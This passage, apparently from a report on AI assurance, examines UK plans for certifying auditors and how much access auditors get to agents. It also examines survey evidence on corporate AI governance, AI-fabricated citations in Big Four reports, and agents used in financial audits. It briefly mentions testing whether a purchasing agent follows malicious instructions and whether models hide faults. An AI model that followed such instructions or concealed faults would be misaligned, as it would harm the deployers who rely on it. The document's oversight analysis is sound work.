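In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance. It could certify or register the individuals who do the work, certify the methods they use, or accredit the firms that employ them. It chose to start with individuals. Best practice is still changing, so a certified method might soon be out of date or suggest a consensus that does not exist. The standards needed for accreditation are also few and narrow.

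The government had reason to worry about methods, since research it cites suggests that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use metrics that could cause harm. Registering auditors will not fix bad metrics, and even a well-qualified auditor needs criteria to assess an agent against.

A consortium to develop the profession began work in June 2026 for an initial one-year term. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the national accreditation service, the research charity the Ada Lovelace Institute and BSI among the members. The consortium's tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills auditors need, and identify the information clients should give them. BSI sells AI certification, so it has a commercial interest in how the profession develops.

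All three tasks were still under way in September 2026, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), and the profession had no agreed skills framework and no body to enforce standards. The government had planned to open an £11 million fund for new assurance methods in spring 2026, but techUK's September programme still referred to the fund "as it opens for applications". The National Physical Laboratory has set up a Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to make different providers' results easier to compare.

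#### How much should auditors see?

The roadmap's work on auditors' access to information may be the part most useful for audits of agents. Auditors told the government that clients often don't provide the information they need, because of commercial secrecy or poor records. The government describes levels of access ranging from documents alone to the inner workings of a model. Each level would let an auditor test something different about the purchasing agent.

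| What the auditor can use | What the auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| Policies and other documents | Whether the company has written suitable limits |
| The agent in a test environment | Whether it splits orders or follows a malicious instruction |
| Live settings, permissions and logs | Whether the real agent has the limits it had in the test |
| The model's training data and inner workings | Whether the model has hidden faults that ordinary tests rarely trigger |

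The first level of access does not support any conclusion about what the agent does. The second and third would support the engagement described above. Auditors of a spending limit rarely need the fourth, because they can check the order system instead. It could matter, though, for a hiring agent whose bias comes from its training data. *Null Compliance* notes that New York's employers and their auditors typically could not get this kind of access, because the vendors held the models and data.

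Vendors have good reasons to refuse auditors access, since a leak could expose trade secrets or customers' data. One proposal is to let auditors run tests in a secure environment without copying anything out of it. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit organisation OpenMined have piloted such a system for testing AI. The government also suggests guidelines on what clients should share, and says it will explore ways to put them into practice. Meanwhile, a deployer can ask for audit access in its next contract with the vendor.

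### Internal audit, certificate or opinion?

A company can get an internal audit, buy an agent with a certificate, or pay for an assurance opinion. Each serves different readers.

| | Internal audit | Certificate | Assurance opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who mainly relies on it | The board and senior managers | Customers comparing vendors | The readers it is written for, such as a board, a customer or a regulator |
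| What it states | How well the controls work, and what managers should fix | That an organisation or product met a standard | Whether a defined subject met stated criteria, in all material respects |
| Who sets the criteria | Usually the auditors, in discussion with managers | The body that owns the standard | The law, a standards body or the company, if the auditor finds them suitable |
| What it can easily miss | Faults that nobody inside the company wants to raise | How the customer has set up the agent | Anything outside the agreed subject and period |

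Internal audit is probably the best place to start for the purchasing agent. Internal auditors know the business, can return whenever the model changes, and can investigate why nobody noticed the order for 300 chairs. An auditor giving an opinion on spending limits would not mention the order, because its £9,000 total was within those limits.

An outside opinion is more useful when the reader has no reason to trust the company. Suppose the company starts running the agent for other businesses and spending their money. Those customers cannot send in their own internal auditors, and they have little reason to rely on the company's assurances. They could ask for an opinion on the limits that protect them, based on criteria they helped to write.

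## Do organisations and advisory firms follow their own principles?

Most large companies have written rules for AI, but surveys suggest that many of them break those rules. The Big Four accounting firms sell advice on governing AI, and each has had to answer for reports with false references. These surveys and cases can't show how often safeguards fail, but they do show that some organisations don't follow their own rules.

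### EY's survey of large American companies

In September, EY (2026) published its AI Risk and Governance Survey of 202 senior AI decision-makers at American public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster.

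Since nearly every company had a policy, at least 45% must have had both a policy and a known bypass. Findings from an earlier EY poll, in March, may explain why: 85% of technology leaders said they put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting, and 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight (EY, 2026).

In the September survey, 91% of the companies were piloting or using agents. About half of those had not adapted their governance to agents, and 85% had some systems that worked without real-time human involvement. Working without such involvement is not necessarily a failure, because IMDA also considers constant human oversight impractical for routine work. More worryingly, 36% reported an AI incident with material negative effects.

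With only 202 respondents, the 47% figure could be off by about seven points either way, even if EY chose the companies at random. It could also be too low because a company that can't detect unauthorised agents can't report what they did.

EY sells AI governance and assurance services. John McLain, who co-wrote the firm's article on the survey, *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026), leads its technology-risk work on AI in the Americas. In the survey, 92% of organisations that put AI through formal assurance reviews found problems, which is the result that most helps this business. Neely adds that the reviews changed decisions about deployment, which is encouraging. But a careful reviewer can find a problem in almost any system, and the 92% figure does not show how serious the problems were or whether the reviewed systems failed less often afterwards.

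### Deloitte's 74% and 21%

Deloitte reports that 74% of companies plan to deploy agents within two years, but only 21% have a mature governance model for them. If both figures cover the same companies, at least 53% plan to deploy agents but currently lack mature governance.

That gap compares future plans with present governance, so it is less alarming than it looks. A company that expects to launch its first agent in 18 months does not need mature controls today, and some plans will slip. In the same survey, only 25% of respondents had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into live use, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Shows AI Adoption Racing Ahead of Governance Readiness*.

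When Deloitte announced its new AI assurance services in August, it quoted the two figures as evidence that clients urgently needed help. The announcement doesn't give the sample size or define "mature", so readers can't tell whether the 21% had tested their controls or only written them down.

### Internal auditors

Internal auditors are supposed to check whether the rest of the company follows its rules. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 90% of internal audit functions use AI and 77% include assessments of AI in their audit plans. At least 13% therefore use AI but do not include assessments of it in their audit plans.

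The 90% figure is plausible. Gartner (2026), a research company that sells advice to audit executives, polled 161 chief audit executives during a webinar in May, and 93% reported some use of AI. But 60% of their audit functions had no formal AI strategy. Much of the use is fairly modest. In a Gartner (2026) poll of 743 audit professionals, the main uses were planning and drafting, and only 30% used AI to test anything. People who attend Gartner webinars may be more interested in AI than other auditors, so actual use could be lower.

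The 77% is harder to interpret because an audit plan would count as including AI whether it involved submitting split orders to a purchasing agent or reading the company's AI policy.

### How much can a company say about its own maturity?

Survey answers about audit readiness depend heavily on the question's wording. Schellman (2026) surveyed 525 American professionals who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI, and 74% thought their organisation could pass an AI audit. The audit and advisory firm Grant Thornton surveyed about 950 senior American business leaders between February and March, and 78% lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. The results probably differ because far fewer people will claim "full confidence" than will say they think they could pass, since companies' readiness can hardly have changed that much in a few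 months.

Schellman compared its 74% with the 27% who called their AI governance fully mature, and concluded in its headline that only 27% "actually are" ready for an audit. The survey does not support that, because both numbers are opinions and Schellman did not audit any of these companies for the survey. A company also may not need a fully mature programme to pass. Schellman sells AI audits and certificates, so it benefits if companies believe they are less prepared than they thought.

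Survey results also depend on who is asked. In EY's survey, 98% of respondents reported a formal AI policy, compared with 38% of the more than 3,400 people polled by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists. EY asked senior people at very large companies, which are more likely to have a policy, and senior people are more likely to know about it.

ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* found that 20% of respondents did not know how people oversee AI decisions where they work. Another 36% said people approve most AI actions in advance, 26% said people review some afterwards, and 11% said people step in only after an alert.

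An older survey by EY (2025) tested 975 executives' knowledge by asking them to pick the right controls for five AI risks. On average, only 12% of all respondents and 11% of chief risk officers answered correctly. EY decided which answers were right, and some of the questions may have been debatable. But if most executives can't match controls to risks, their opinion that their own controls are mature is weak evidence.

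Questions about specific actions are more useful. Christopher Alkan reports in the accountants' magazine *AB* that only one in five of Grant Thornton's respondents had tested a plan for responding to an AI failure. Respondents can exaggerate this too, but a test is easier to check than "maturity" because it should leave a dated list of what went wrong. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that 75% of boards had approved major AI investments and 48% had set no expectations for governing AI, so at least 23% had approved investments without setting expectations.

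### Do better-governed companies have fewer failures?

The closest thing to an answer is a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, published in December by EY and the research firm Oxford Economics. EY reports in its press release that 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% could monitor, detect and recover from mistakes across most or all of their agents. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* adds that 21% let agents start financial transactions and 19% let them sign and carry out contracts. Only 65% said they could immediately stop an agent or revoke its access.

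EY compared the 6% with everyone else.

| | With the full controls | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped every incorrect agent action before it took effect, among those that had seen one | 77% | 62% |
| More willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval | 54% | 33% |
| More willing to let agents make regulatory filings without prior approval | 46% | 24% |
| Named time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit | 64% | 39% |

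The first row matters most because it compares failures, not just attitudes or savings. Organisations with the full controls were 15 percentage points more likely to say they had stopped every incorrect action, but 23% of them still could not say this.

The first group had only about 105 organisations, so even if they had all seen an incorrect action and EY had chosen them at random, the true difference could be from about 7 to 23 points. As EconoTimes notes, the survey also can't show that the controls caused the difference. An organisation that can afford full monitoring may also have better engineers, or use its agents for easier work.

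The controls could also look less effective than they are, because an organisation with poor monitoring might report that it stopped every incorrect action when it had failed to notice the others. EY also did not ask how serious the problems were. The 99% of respondents who had seen at least one problem or near miss that needed someone to step in could have been reporting anything from a misspelt email to the theft of £960,000.

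Other evidence concerns revenue more than failures. Alkan writes that Grant Thornton found "well-governed" users of AI nearly four times as likely to report revenue growth from it. Axios appears to report the same comparison, 58% against 15%, but describes the two groups as companies that had fully integrated AI and companies still piloting it. A company can fully integrate AI without governing it well, and companies that are growing may have more money to spend on both.

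A company with purchasing agents at 40 sites, for example, could run a better test by adding a cumulative spending limit at 20 sites chosen at random and comparing losses between the two groups after six months. None of these surveys did anything similar.

### False references in the Big Four's reports

The accounting firms' published reports offer evidence of how the firms use AI themselves, and outsiders can check it. Between 2025 and 2026, reports from all four firms turned out to contain references that did not match real sources.

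In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report on welfare for which Deloitte Australia had charged about $290,000. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, became suspicious when he saw that the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book outside her field. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI. The firm maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

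In May 2026, EY Canada withdrew a study of loyalty programmes that contained fake footnotes and other apparent AI inventions. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* mentions the withdrawal but no explanation from EY. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, says its investigation prompted the withdrawal.

In June 2026, GPTZero examined an October 2025 KPMG report on customer service and AI agents. It found that only five of the 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, and that about half of the factual claims they were meant to support appeared to be false or misattributed. For example, KPMG cited a railway company's 2019 press release as evidence that the company used AI agents. The report also made false claims about how the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London used AI. All four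 organisations disputed the claims, and the Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*.

Many of the 40 bad citations were loose paraphrases of real titles, often with the wrong author or no link, while others matched no real source. KPMG removed the report and began reviewing how it came to be published. The firm said it expects its staff to follow its AI guidelines, "including human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources".

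**PwC Middle East.** In July 2026, GPTZero flagged fake footnotes, invented citations and unverifiable claims in four PwC reports from 2024 to 2026. *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, includes no response from PwC. The evidence here is the weakest of the four cases because the entry describes no independent check of GPTZero's findings and was largely written by AI.

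Law firms have made similar mistakes. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, whose analysis of the American bank guidance appears earlier, apologised to a judge for a court filing that contained several AI fabrications.

### What do the reports show about agents?

These were written reports, and there is no evidence that an agent published any of them without a person's involvement, so they are poor evidence about how often agents make mistakes. They are better evidence about human review, which most published principles rely on to catch those mistakes. KPMG's guidelines called for human review, and the other firms also say they keep people in charge of AI, but the errors still reached the public.

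References are also easier to check than much of what agents do. At five minutes each, someone could have looked up all 45 of KPMG's citations in less than four hours, without a payment deadline approaching. A manager who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day has far less time for each.

It is still unclear whether anyone did the checks. GPTZero's Paul Esau suspects that nobody at KPMG double-checked the citations, claims or sources, but he has not shown this. The explanation matters because the remedies differ:

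- If staff skipped the review, the firm could make its publishing system refuse any report without a named person's record that each source exists.
- If staff did the review but missed the errors, the firm should plant false references in drafts and measure how many its reviewers catch. Another signature would not help much.

KPMG's report also shows how hard it can be to undo an action that seems reversible. A firm can take down a report in minutes, but trade publications and a Czech newspaper had already repeated KPMG's claims, and ChatGPT and Gemini were citing them. The same could happen if a company's agent sent customers the wrong information and the company later corrected its website.

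These cases do not give an error rate, because GPTZero looked for bad reports among the many that the Big Four publish. Each firm is also a network of national businesses, so practice in one may not hold in another. PwC Singapore has reviewers check everything its research agents draft, but that is little evidence of what PwC's staff did in the Middle East. The same applies to KPMG's AIUC-1 certificate, which the American firm announced two months after the report was taken down and which covers a different system.

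Most of the faulty reports were also marketing material, which may get less scrutiny than paid work, but a government had paid for Deloitte's report.

### Agents in the firms' own audits

The firms are now using agents in their most heavily regulated work, the audit of companies' accounts. In April 2026, EY added agents to EY Canvas, the system its staff use for about 160,000 audits a year. Alkan reports that the agents can help assign tasks, write review notes, start requests to clients and answer questions with references to their sources. EY planned to add agents later in 2026 to gather evidence and prepare audit documents, and expects agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028.

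EY tests and certifies these tools before release, then monitors them for drift, a gradual change in how a model behaves. It also has auditors decide whether an agent's output is accurate and relevant. The published principles recommend much the same safeguards. Alkan does not report how many faults the tests found or how often auditors correct the agents.

PwC is moving just as quickly and plans to use AI throughout its audits of 2026 accounts. Its main stated safeguard is also human oversight, according to *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight* (Cohn, 2026). KPMG has built agents into its own audit system, and Deloitte launched a platform for agents in 2025.

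Audits have more safeguards than marketing reports because firms have to follow the profession's rules on quality management and regulators inspect their work. But auditors who review agents are as prone to automation bias as anyone else, and they may have a lot to review. KPMG wants to analyse all of a client's records instead of a sample. EY's system already processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries a year, or almost 9 million per audit on average. If software flagged only one line in 10,000, the average audit team would have to look into nearly 900 lines.

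The loss of skills that IMDA warns about could affect reviewers too. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch association of IT auditors, expects that junior auditors will judge AI's work on tasks they no longer do themselves, such as matching accounts and reading documents.

#### What regulators have found

Paoli reports that in June 2025 the UK's accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, warned that the Big Four were using AI and other automated tools in their audits but failing to monitor how the tools affected audit quality.

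The warning came ten months before EY's new agents, so the firms may have improved since. But the monitoring EY describes does not fully answer the regulator's criticism, because checking for drift only shows whether a tool still behaves as it did at launch. An agent that has missed a certain kind of false invoice since its first day will show no drift, but the audits will still be worse.

The Dutch financial regulator, AFM, made AI tools in audits a supervisory priority for 2026. In December 2025 it published 12 "building blocks" that cover governance, data quality and security in the use of such tools. Inspectors can now compare firms against a common set of expectations, but the building blocks are not evidence that firms meet them.

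A firm could test whether its agents improve its audits by giving past audits with known errors to two sets of teams, one with agents and one without. Counting the errors each set finds would measure audit quality directly, and would account for agents' mistakes that auditors fail to notice.
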